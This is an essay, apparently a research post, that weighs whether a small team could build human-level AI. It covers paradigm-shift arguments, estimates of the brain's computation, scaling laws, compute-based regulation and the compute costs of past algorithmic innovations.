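Byrnes's case for a simple core of intelligence depends on a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he presents one objection as typical of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI will advance. The objection is that a method that gave vastly better AI would be worth a fortune, so companies employ thousands of capable people to look for one. If such a method existed, somebody would probably have found it.

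Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where so much profit is at stake. But he lists a few things that could arguably have come much earlier, including wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the nuclear chain reaction and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which attracted attention in 2025 and has its thickest part nearer the hands. He also mentions the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who with others found a simple and elegant way to reason about cause and effect after researchers had been confused about it for decades.

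Suitcase design improved slowly, but hardly anyone was paid to work on it, so it is weak evidence about a field with thousands of well-paid researchers. Pearl's work is better evidence that one person can make a major discovery alone, since he worked mostly with paper and thought, but nobody stood to make a fortune by making that discovery first.

The nuclear chain reaction had stakes comparable to AGI's, but it is a poor precedent for a small team. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933 but did not know which element to use. After chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, groups in Paris and New York both found within months that it released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. The first reactor, in 1942, took hundreds of tonnes of graphite and government funding. Byrnes accepts that missing physics caused the delay, and says that AI could likewise need some missing piece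 of theory. That is possible, but the theory might then reach everybody at the same time, as news of fission did.

His other main example was the Riemann hypothesis, still unproved when he wrote in June 2025. He imagined a critic objecting that companies would surely have solved it if they had spent as much on it as on AI, and he replied that they might have, but not necessarily.

In November 2026 a proof found with AI settled the question, which in one respect strengthens Byrnes's reply. Generations of brilliant people who badly wanted a proof had missed it, so their failure was only weak evidence that none existed. The failure so far to find a better learning algorithm may likewise be weak evidence that there isn't one.

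In other respects, the proof weakens Byrnes's argument. Unaided mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and it was proved soon after AI systems that had cost billions to develop became good at mathematics. His imaginary critic would have predicted roughly this. The proof also weakens his answer to another objection, that AI will discover the next paradigm before people do. Byrnes expected LLMs to help with research in much the same way as PyTorch or Google, but AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis clearly does more than that.

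The comparison is limited because a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, whereas the only sure way to find out whether a new learning algorithm works is to train a model with it. AI could therefore be much better at finding proofs than at finding paradigms.

### Thirty person-years or a few million

Byrnes guesses that once somebody has found a new approach and gotten a first impressive result, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 more person-years of work. Ten people could do that in three years or less. Superintelligence here means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says the same step takes millions of person-years in "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, though AI systems do most of that work. At $200,000 per person-year, 30 person-years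 would cost $6 million, and a million would cost $200 billion.

The estimate leaves out everything before the first impressive result, which Byrnes thinks is most of the work. He imagines researchers playing with small models for years and getting little attention. A small team could then finish the work, but it would rely largely on what others had published.

Byrnes expects the last stage to be short because a brain-like AI would learn differently from an LLM. LLMs became useful early because imitating human text gave them a great deal of knowledge that they didn't have to work out themselves. A brain-like AI would have no such shortcut, so it would do nothing impressive until it understood the world about as well as a person does, and by then its developers would have solved most of the problems. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing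 against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it superhuman then takes little extra work. Developers could also run the new AI faster, make it bigger and copy it. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who replied to Byrnes at length, thinks this skips a stage, because the first version of a technology is usually poor. An early brain-like AI might need a thousand times more computation than a brain for the same work, and somebody with an enormous cluster could get useful results from it long before it ran well on cheap hardware. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip, a richer group will use a clumsier version to automate much of AI research. People would also combine the new method with LLMs,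 which would make the change more gradual. He estimates that even AlphaZero's design needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled play to play far beyond the best humans. That increase is not much for a large lab, but it would turn a $100,000 project into one costing $3 million to $30 million.

Byrnes answers that now that LLMs exist, nobody will be impressed by a new kind of AI until it does things LLMs can't, so the clumsy versions would come before his thirty person-years begin. Another reader supported him with the example of a steam engine. Inventors developed the engine through many cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in. If researchers are copying the brain, progress could be just as sudden.

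This makes a short final stage more plausible, but it moves the work to an earlier stage. It also assumes that researchers will copy the brain, though most of AI's successful methods came from trial and improvement. Greenblatt estimated about a 3 per cent chance that a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. He considered teams with less computing power than 32 leading AI chips and counted only cases in which no larger group had built powerful AI first. Allowing the team two years, as Byrnes does, would raise the figure, but probably not enough to make this outcome likely.

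Byrnes later looked for evidence in the history of LLMs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which describes two schools of thought. The first, which he associates with Christiano, holds that people who start using a method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. The second holds that there are always many improvements left, which together make an enormous difference but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes sides with Christiano here. If they are right, a new method would not need long refinement by a large industry.

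Byrnes estimates that improvements to core learning algorithms since the transformer made training at most about ten times more efficient between 2018 and early 2026. He relies heavily on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). In that paper's small-scale experiments, the individual innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Byrnes says he wrote his post quickly and has never trained an LLM.

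If he is right, the learning algorithm improved in a few large steps, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But Byrnes attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, some of it written by paid experts, and to tuning software for each new generation of chips. Hanson had this kind of work in mind, and large companies are good at it. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could do without most of it because it would need little training data or compute. But the two sides disagree about whether such an AI is possible.

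### How often a new paradigm arrives

The blogger Scott Alexander has tried to estimate how long the wait for the next big idea might be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which he wrote in 2026, is an answer to people who think that AGI must be far off because LLMs can't get there. Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to today's systems:

| Date | Landmark |
|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks |
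| 1967 | Networks with several layers |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning |
| 2017 | The transformer |
| 2022 | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers |
| 2024 | Models that reason step by step before answering |

He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its usual mathematical form, if *t* years have passed since the last event, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of another idea as important within nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, so there is a 25 per cent chance of one within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which is sixteen years old on his list, the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance within about five years.

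This method is crude. Applied in 1976, nine years after the second landmark, it would have given an even chance of the next one by 1985, but the next one on Alexander's list came in 2010. The method gave a wait that long about a one in five chance, so it wasn't badly wrong, but it wasn't very useful either. The answer also depends on which landmarks you count. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the method suggests, because there are now far more researchers and AI is starting to help them.

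On his account, LLMs depended on six major advances over about seventy years, and no single one of them would have produced today's systems. A small team might make the seventh, but that would be enough for AGI only if no further advances were needed.

Alexander thinks large labs would then take over quickly. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went on scaling up, which the labs have now done. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, a lab willing to bet on it could immediately supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. A small team that published its discovery might therefore be ahead for only a few months. To stay ahead longer, it would need to keep the method secret and run it on hardware it could afford.

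But he also says that the labs won't risk much on new paradigms while LLMs keep improving. Small groups would therefore face less competition in neglected areas. Alexander expects the labs to try existing alternatives if LLMs ever stop improving, and some of those could well come from outsiders.

### Whether LLMs get there first

All of this assumes that AGI needs a new paradigm. Byrnes is confident that it does. In an interview in early 2026, he extended his argument about human culture, saying that millions of humans sealed off for thousands of years would invent science and an economy, but millions of LLMs would not. LLMs can work with a new idea while it is in the text in front of them, but they can't keep building on it for years as a person can. He thinks retraining them on their own conclusions would lock in their mistakes.

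This is a fair description of a weakness, but a system could have it and still do most intellectual work. Byrnes admitted that LLMs had become more capable than he would have guessed, and said he had no firm opinion about how many jobs they could take over. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to argue that AI of the present kind struggles with anything truly new, though it doesn't refute his thought experiment, because a proof is a much smaller project than building a civilisation. But a lab needs its AI to be good at AI research, not to rebuild civilisation unaided, and people can go on supplying new data and training new versions.

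Forecasts of when that will happen moved sharply in the autumn of 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's expectations had hardly changed. Even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50 per cent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

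Then METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to what most people mean by AGI, would arrive before 2028.

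The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' methods give dates from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November, even with the most aggressive assumptions, and they could not say with confidence why it was wrong. The forecast has moved far in three months and could move back, though most of their methods pointed to 2027.

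If they are right, the self-improving machine that Yudkowsky imagined is beginning to appear, but in the data centres of the largest companies, which have thousands of employees and billions of dollars to spend on it. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the next paradigm would take 5 to 25 years, which puts it in 2030 at the earliest. By then the labs could have had AIs searching for it for two or three years. Someone who hopes to find the missing idea without help from such AIs may have only about a year before that search begins.

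## How much computing power human-level AI would need

Whoever finds a new method still needs computing power to train an AI with it. The frontier labs pay hundreds of millions of dollars to train LLMs, but a different kind of AI might learn with far less computation. Nobody can measure what an undiscovered method would need, so people who estimate it usually start with how much computing a human brain does while growing up.

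### A childhood of computation

The calculation multiplies the brain's operations per second by the number of seconds in a childhood. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used a billion seconds, or about 32 years, as the time from birth to an intelligent person's peak productivity.

The brain's computing power is hard to estimate because neurons don't do arithmetic. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and put most weight on a method that counts signals. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a signal crosses each one every one to ten seconds on average. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He thought it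 more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists other published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. They vary partly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail a copy would need.

The table shows what different estimates would mean for someone paying for the computing power. The gaming card does 10¹⁴ operations per second, slightly more than the top speed of Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in 2022. The last column assumes data-centre chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $2 an hour.

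| Brain's useful operations per second | Total over a billion seconds | Time on one gaming card | Cost on rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10²¹ FLOP | 4 months | $1,400 |
| 10¹³ | 10²² FLOP | 3 years | $14,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ FLOP | 32 years | $140,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 95 years | $420,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 years | $1.4 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 years | $140 million |

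In mid-2025 one commentator estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would cost about $200,000. That is half the figure in the table, which implies cheaper chips or better use of them. He expected the cost to fall to about $30,000 in five years. If it has fallen at that rate, it is now about $120,000. At the end of 2026, a childhood of computation therefore probably costs between $100,000 and $400,000. Carmack could pay that many times over, and so could a small company with one willing investor.

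### The one-GPU guess

Byrnes's estimates don't quite agree with each other, but all are at least fifteen times lower than 3 × 10²³ FLOP. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that one gaming card, or GPU, would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take the card more than six years. In a note to the same post, he says "many months" on one card, though he expects that researchers would use ten or so data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Those chips would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, for around $7,000.

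A card that exactly matched the brain's computing power would need a whole childhood to train. Training could take months only if the brain's useful computation is far below what the card can do, as Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He takes the low end of Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses and how often they fire. He allows one FLOP per signal, because on one plausible account a neuron's branches compute "just some ANDs and ORs". That gives at most 10¹⁴ operations per second.

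Byrnes then cuts the figure by a further factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate neurons. Similarly, multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop is orders of magnitude faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator to multiply them. He later added a real case, the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Ordinary PCs at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a programmer struggled to get a perfect imitation to run at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz machine.

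The principle is sound, but Byrnes says he offers no justification for the size of the cut. That size is decisive because it moves his estimate from the third row of the table to the first. A gaming card's top speed may also overstate how fast it could run a brain-like algorithm. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large blocks of mostly nonzero numbers. Most of the brain's synapses are silent at any given moment, and an algorithm that worked the same way could leave much of the chip idle.

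Byrnes's estimate is also weak on memory. He first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit on a gaming card. After being reminded of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times what an RTX 4090 holds. He kept his main estimate of a 75 per cent chance that one gaming PC could run a human-level AGI at human speed. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, thought training would take about a thousand cards, because of memory rather than speed.

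That 75 per cent is for running an AGI, and training one could take much more computation. Training today's models takes vastly more computation than running them. Byrnes points out that the ratio is much smaller for people, since raising an engineer to the age of twenty takes only about twenty times as much brain activity as the engineer's next year of work. If a brain-like AI had the same ratio, anyone who could run it fast enough could also train it.

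Carmack has made a similar argument about data. When he announced his company, he said that a year of life at 30 frames per second comes to about a billion frames, which would fit on a thumb drive, and that a one-year-old is clearly intelligent. (A one-terabyte drive would hold only about a thousand bytes per frame, so the image quality would be poor.) By the usual rule for estimating training compute, a billion-parameter network that took in each frame as a hundred fragments would need 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about ten weeks on one gaming card. One person could therefore afford to process as much video as an infant sees, but this doesn't show that any known method would turn the video into an infant's understanding, and infants also start with whatever evolution has built into them.

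### Why many researchers expect to need more

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1990s that hardware determines how fast AI advances, calling computer power "the pacing factor for AI" (quoted in Carlsmith). He scaled up from the retina to estimate that the whole brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. They did, roughly on time, but human-level AI did not appear on them. His argument explains well why neural networks stalled for decades. It no longer gives much reason to think a lone researcher would fail, because by his own estimate affordable hardware is already fast enough. To give such a reason, it would need a higher estimate of the brain's computing power or some reason why training an AI should take more computation than a brain performs during childhood.

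The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error). Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept trying to build human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, through search and learning, eventually did better every time. Decades passed before hardware was powerful enough for neural networks, which fits the same pattern, as Epoch AI notes in a guide to Cotra's forecast.

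Sutton's lesson is more encouraging for small teams than people sometimes assume, because it favours simple, general programs that one person can write. Sutton himself later joined Carmack's company. But these methods improve with more compute, so whoever has the most compute can improve them fastest.

Scaling laws make this precise. These are measured relations between a model's performance and the resources used to train it. For language models the usual measure is loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. In one widely used version,

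loss = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

where C is the training compute in FLOP and 1.7 is the part that no amount of compute removes. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP gives a loss of about 2.55. A million dollars' worth, 7 × 10²³, gives 1.92, and a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ gives 1.78. Halving the removable part takes about 90 times as much compute.

Scaling laws make spending attractive to a well-funded lab because it can predict the improvement in advance. A researcher with an untested idea can't promise investors a predictable improvement. However, the laws differ by type of model. Byrnes notes that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, already follow different curves, and he expects a new paradigm to have its own. Scaling laws therefore explain why better-funded groups win when everyone uses the same method, but we can't use them to predict what a different method would cost.

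Cotra's report was the most thorough attempt to estimate the cost without knowing the method. It forecast when anyone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second would use 10²⁴ FLOP over a childhood, but Cotra thought machine learning would need about a thousand times that. GPT-3 had been trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text without becoming transformative, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start in learning about faces, objects and language.

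Even after this increase, Cotra gave the childhood estimate a weight of only 5 per cent. If it were right, she reasoned, a company could already have built a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. She preferred estimates that scaled up the neural networks of 2020 to the size of a brain. These ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. At present rental prices, even 10³¹ FLOP would cost about $14 trillion. If methods have become three times more efficient every year since 2020, the cost would be about $20 billion.

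Cotra's highest estimate assumed that researchers would have to repeat evolution. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Most of the computing probably happened in tiny creatures, so she imagined 10²¹ nematode worms alive at any moment, each doing 10⁴ operations per second. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would cost about a billion times what the world produces in a year. She gave this estimate a weight of 10 per cent. She thought people could improve on evolution in obvious ways, such as by using smaller populations, so the estimate is best read as a rough ceiling.

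The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10²⁰, so we can't learn much from the brain alone. Recent training runs are better evidence. Grok 4's training in 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 1,700 childhoods at 3 × 10²³ each. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Cotra's forecast. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Frontier systems can do much of what educated people do, and considerably more in mathematics, but they still can't do the full range of human intellectual work. With the labs' current methods, then, one childhood of computation is far too little to produce human-level AI.

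The same review supports the people who bet on compute. Cotra's middle forecast was around 2050. Alexander finds that she was right to treat progress as smooth and measurable, and that her main mistake was to expect methods to improve by about 30 per cent a year when they were getting three times better each year. Total progress was a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with about 3.6 implied by her forecast. With the corrected numbers, a later version of her model gives 2030. Better methods account for a large share of this progress, so ideas matter, but most of these ideas improved a paradigm that already used enormous amounts of compute.

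### A floor for the first version

Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining the brain, and the first machine to do the same job will probably be much less efficient. Cotra cites a comparison by Paul Christiano in which human-made devices typically cost a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. If the first AGI of a new kind needed a thousand times the computation a brain does in childhood, as Greenblatt's description of a clumsy early version suggests, training it would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $400 million. Its discoverer would then need a frontier lab to train it. Experiments before the final training run would add to the cost.

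Byrnes's estimate of what a gaming PC could do is open to this objection, because it refers to AGI three years after people widely know how to build it, when they have had time to make it efficient. But he expects the efficiency work to come early. He argues that a university group or start-up with a promising algorithm would try to reach human level on the machines it had, and that nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it to weeks. That seems reasonable for the first tenfold or so gain in efficiency, but a thousandfold gain requires either a long time or a lot of luck, and meanwhile a richer group that heard of the idea could buy the compute.

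AGI could need less computation than the human brain uses. Christiano also pointed out that a program can play superhuman chess with far less computation than an insect's brain uses, and he thought it conceivable that a crow-sized intelligence designed for science would outdo people at it. But chess programs became that efficient only after decades of work, and the first computer to beat the world champion, in 1997, was a machine IBM had built for the purpose. The brain's computation is therefore a fair guide to the minimum a first AGI is likely to need, though later versions may need much less.

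### Whether cheap models catch up

A small team might not need a large budget if it waits. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that models trained on a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the best ones.

They compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough in their model for 10²⁰ FLOP. One spends $1,000 on every new model forever. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit equally from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computation go 2.8 times as far. The poorer developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9 times a year and the richer one's 14 times. Putting both into the scaling law gives the difference in loss:

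| Years after the start | Richer developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, because both developers' models approach the same limit of 1.7 and the leader has less and less room to improve. (With an older scaling law, the gap peaks after about ten years.) Spending can't keep growing as assumed for long, since the $110 trillion in the last row is about what the whole world produces in a year. But in this calculation, the gap changes little if the richer developer stops increasing its budget after five years.

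The empirical evidence for the argument is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models within a fixed price range for users had been quickly catching up with the best models on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. When they instead grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or even seemed to grow.

The main objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that a small difference in loss may hide a large difference in ability. Very little ordinary text contains arithmetic, so learning its rules lowers a model's average loss only slightly, even though the model can then do sums. In a contest, a slight advantage can also be enough to win nearly every time. The limit of 1.7 applies to predicting text that people have already written. Labs increasingly train models by trial and error or on material that other models produce, and nobody knows of a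 similar limit for those methods.

A year later, the same group proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap always closes on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a maximum, it closes only if the score grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1 per cent of the steps in a task and another on 0.1 per cent. They complete a ten-step task 90 and 99 per cent of the time, a difference many users would hardly notice. But the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while the second has the same chance on a task of about 690. The cheaper, less accurate model is therefore good enough for checking short pieces of code but not for a month of independent research. Under the scaling law,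 even halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

Scientific research looks more like the second case, so I expect the gap to last longest in the work that matters most for building AGI. The model also assumes that everyone shares the same algorithmic progress, but most of that progress comes from organisations that could keep it secret. Fogelson and colleagues accept that secrecy would slow the catching up, but say it wouldn't stop it as long as some improvements still spread.

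Even if all the assumptions hold, the developer with $1,000 in the 2025 model matches the $340 million system only about nine years after it appears. This would give people cheap access to powerful AI, but it would not help a small team build the first AGI, because a better-funded developer would have built it about nine years earlier.

### What low requirements would mean for regulation

Governments trying to track powerful AI mostly look for large amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note that European rules single out models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, that American rules have focused on 10²⁶, and that the United States also restricts exports of advanced chips. The figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a childhood is less than a thirtieth of the lower threshold. Byrnes's ten chips running for two weeks would use about one two-thousandth of that threshold.

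*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that once someone has developed the new AI paradigm it describes, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and that knowing where the giant data centres are and what they are running would help governments only marginally. Inspectors could not check every consumer graphics card either, because individuals had already bought most of the roughly 130,000 RTX 4090s sold by early 2023.

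Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators might have to control data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead. Byrnes doubts that any government could stop people from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. When the United States restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s, the software spread anyway and courts found the restrictions unconstitutional. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes also thinks a high training cost would give less protection than it seems to, because he expects that thieves would sooner or later put a trained AGI's parameters on the dark web, where many people could afford to adapt them.

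But monitoring looks much more useful if the first version is a thousand times less efficient than a brain. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP exceeds both thresholds and needs tens of thousands of chips for months, which is hard to hide. Governments would then have a period when only a few known organisations could build such a system. In the 2025 model, chips and algorithms together make training 3.9 times cheaper each year, so the cost would fall a thousandfold in about five years. After that, the same system would cost $400,000 to train, and no one could detect it by counting large data centres.

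## What it costs to discover a new method

To discover a new AI method, someone has to think of it and show that it works, usually by training small models with and without it. If those experiments are cheap, a small team could make the discovery even if only a frontier lab could afford the full training run. Published papers suggest that the experiments behind many important methods cost very little. Yet the labs spend several times more on experiments and other development than on the final training of the models they release. Either the published experiments are a small part of the work, or the labs' development spending also pays for something else.

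### Thirty-six innovations

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first systematic attempt to measure how much compute such experiments use. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), listed 36 innovations that developers had used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He drew them from the technical reports on two leading 2024 models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, and on their predecessors.

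For each innovation, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper, including variants trained only for comparison. He also recorded the top speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips at once but only for a short time. The table gives seven examples. It converts the hardware into an equivalent number of H100s, the standard Nvidia data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, and again prices computation at $2 per chip-hour.

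| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | $13 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of the network | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | $56 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | $24 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 | Negligible |
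| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up the transformer's main step | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 | $860 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Show how large a model to train on a given budget | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown | $150,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several fragments at once | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | $530,000 |

The transformer's eight inventors used one machine with eight P100 chips, which would have needed about two weeks to run all the experiments in their paper. At the cheaper mid-2025 price of $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the same computation would cost $27. If each inventor spent three months on the project, their time cost $400,000 at $200,000 per person-year.

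Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of these do the same arithmetic in a different order or divide it differently among chips. This doesn't change the results, so nobody has to train a whole model to check them. But an individual couldn't afford to develop all nine. One method for dividing a model among chips used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s, which would rent for about $1,000 an hour.

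About half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. That was around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would now cost less than $3,000. About half of the 36, though not all the same ones, used hardware no faster than eight H100s, which together rent for $16 an hour. Someone with little money faces both limits at once, and by Barnett's figures only 12 to 14 of the innovations fall within both. These include important ones such as the transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention.

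All 36 together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $2 million worth, and multi-token prediction accounts for a quarter of that.

More recent innovations cost much more to discover. Barnett found that computation per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that used a negligible amount. Computation per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the cost per innovation roughly doubled annually. Of the eight innovations from 2024, one used about $4,000 worth of computation and the other seven used between $90,000 and $530,000 worth.

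If the trend continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP to discover in 2028. That would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $670,000 at the cheaper rate, and would take a thousand H100s a month. A start-up with investors could pay for one such discovery, but few individuals could.

However, researchers' growing use of computation doesn't prove that they need more of it to discover new methods. Those with more chips run more and larger experiments, and Barnett found that total computation went up with the speed of the hardware available. Five of the eight innovations from 2024 came from DeepSeek, which was testing methods for its own large models and had good reason to test them at close to full size. A university group with the same ideas might have published after much smaller tests.

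### What the published experiments leave out

Barnett's totals leave out most failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the earlier research that a method builds on. The transformer, for example, relied on several years of work on attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to the most relevant words, and the $56 doesn't include any of that work. A first paper also rarely shows that a method still works in a model thousands of times larger. Other researchers often show that later, at much greater expense.

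Barnett's totals also err in the other direction, because most of these researchers had no need to economise. With less compute, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. The totals are therefore a minimum for the compute the researchers used, but they might have needed less.

A few open projects have published fuller accounts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of open language models, took 6.85 million chip-hours of development and 1.49 million for the final training runs. At $2 per chip-hour, development would cost about $14 million and the final runs about $3 million. Ai2, the non-profit institute that built Olmo 3, says that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort is exploratory.

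The share of compute used for the final training run varies a lot between projects. According to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), the final training of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, took less than 4 per cent of the project's compute. Failed experiments took 10 per cent, and debugging runs took about as much as the final training. For BLOOM, an earlier open language model, the final run took 31 per cent of the compute that its developers counted.

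These ratios describe the building of whole models, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of discovering one method. But even if the unreported work behind the transformer was a hundred times the reported work, it would cost less than $6,000 today. The same multiple would bring multi-token prediction to $53 million. Unreported work therefore hardly affects the case that small groups could once discover important methods cheaply, but it matters much more for whether they still can.

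Barnett also left out post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. A post-training run has usually been cheaper than pretraining, but finding out what works takes many runs. According to a book published by Manning, developing a post-training recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much compute as the last few runs. Developing Tülu 3, an open recipe, took on the order of a thousand or more experiments and evaluations on a model with 7 billion parameters. Barnett could study only open models, so his list also omits methods that frontier labs have kept secret.

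### Some compute, but not the most

Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who gave Carmack his reading list, has made the best-known recent argument that research doesn't need a frontier lab's compute. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that researchers tried many ideas from 2012 to 2020, then mostly scaled up one recipe from about 2020 to 2025. Companies liked scaling because the improvement was predictable. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything, so the field is returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers.

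His evidence is similar to Barnett's. Sutskever and his colleagues trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, and the same computation would cost a dollar or two today. He recalled that the transformer's inventors used between 8 and 64 chips, and he guessed that 64 chips from 2017 would equal about two modern ones. That guess overrates the old chips, since one H100 has a higher top speed than all 64 combined. He added that even OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was arguably not the most compute-heavy project in the world, but he gave no figure.

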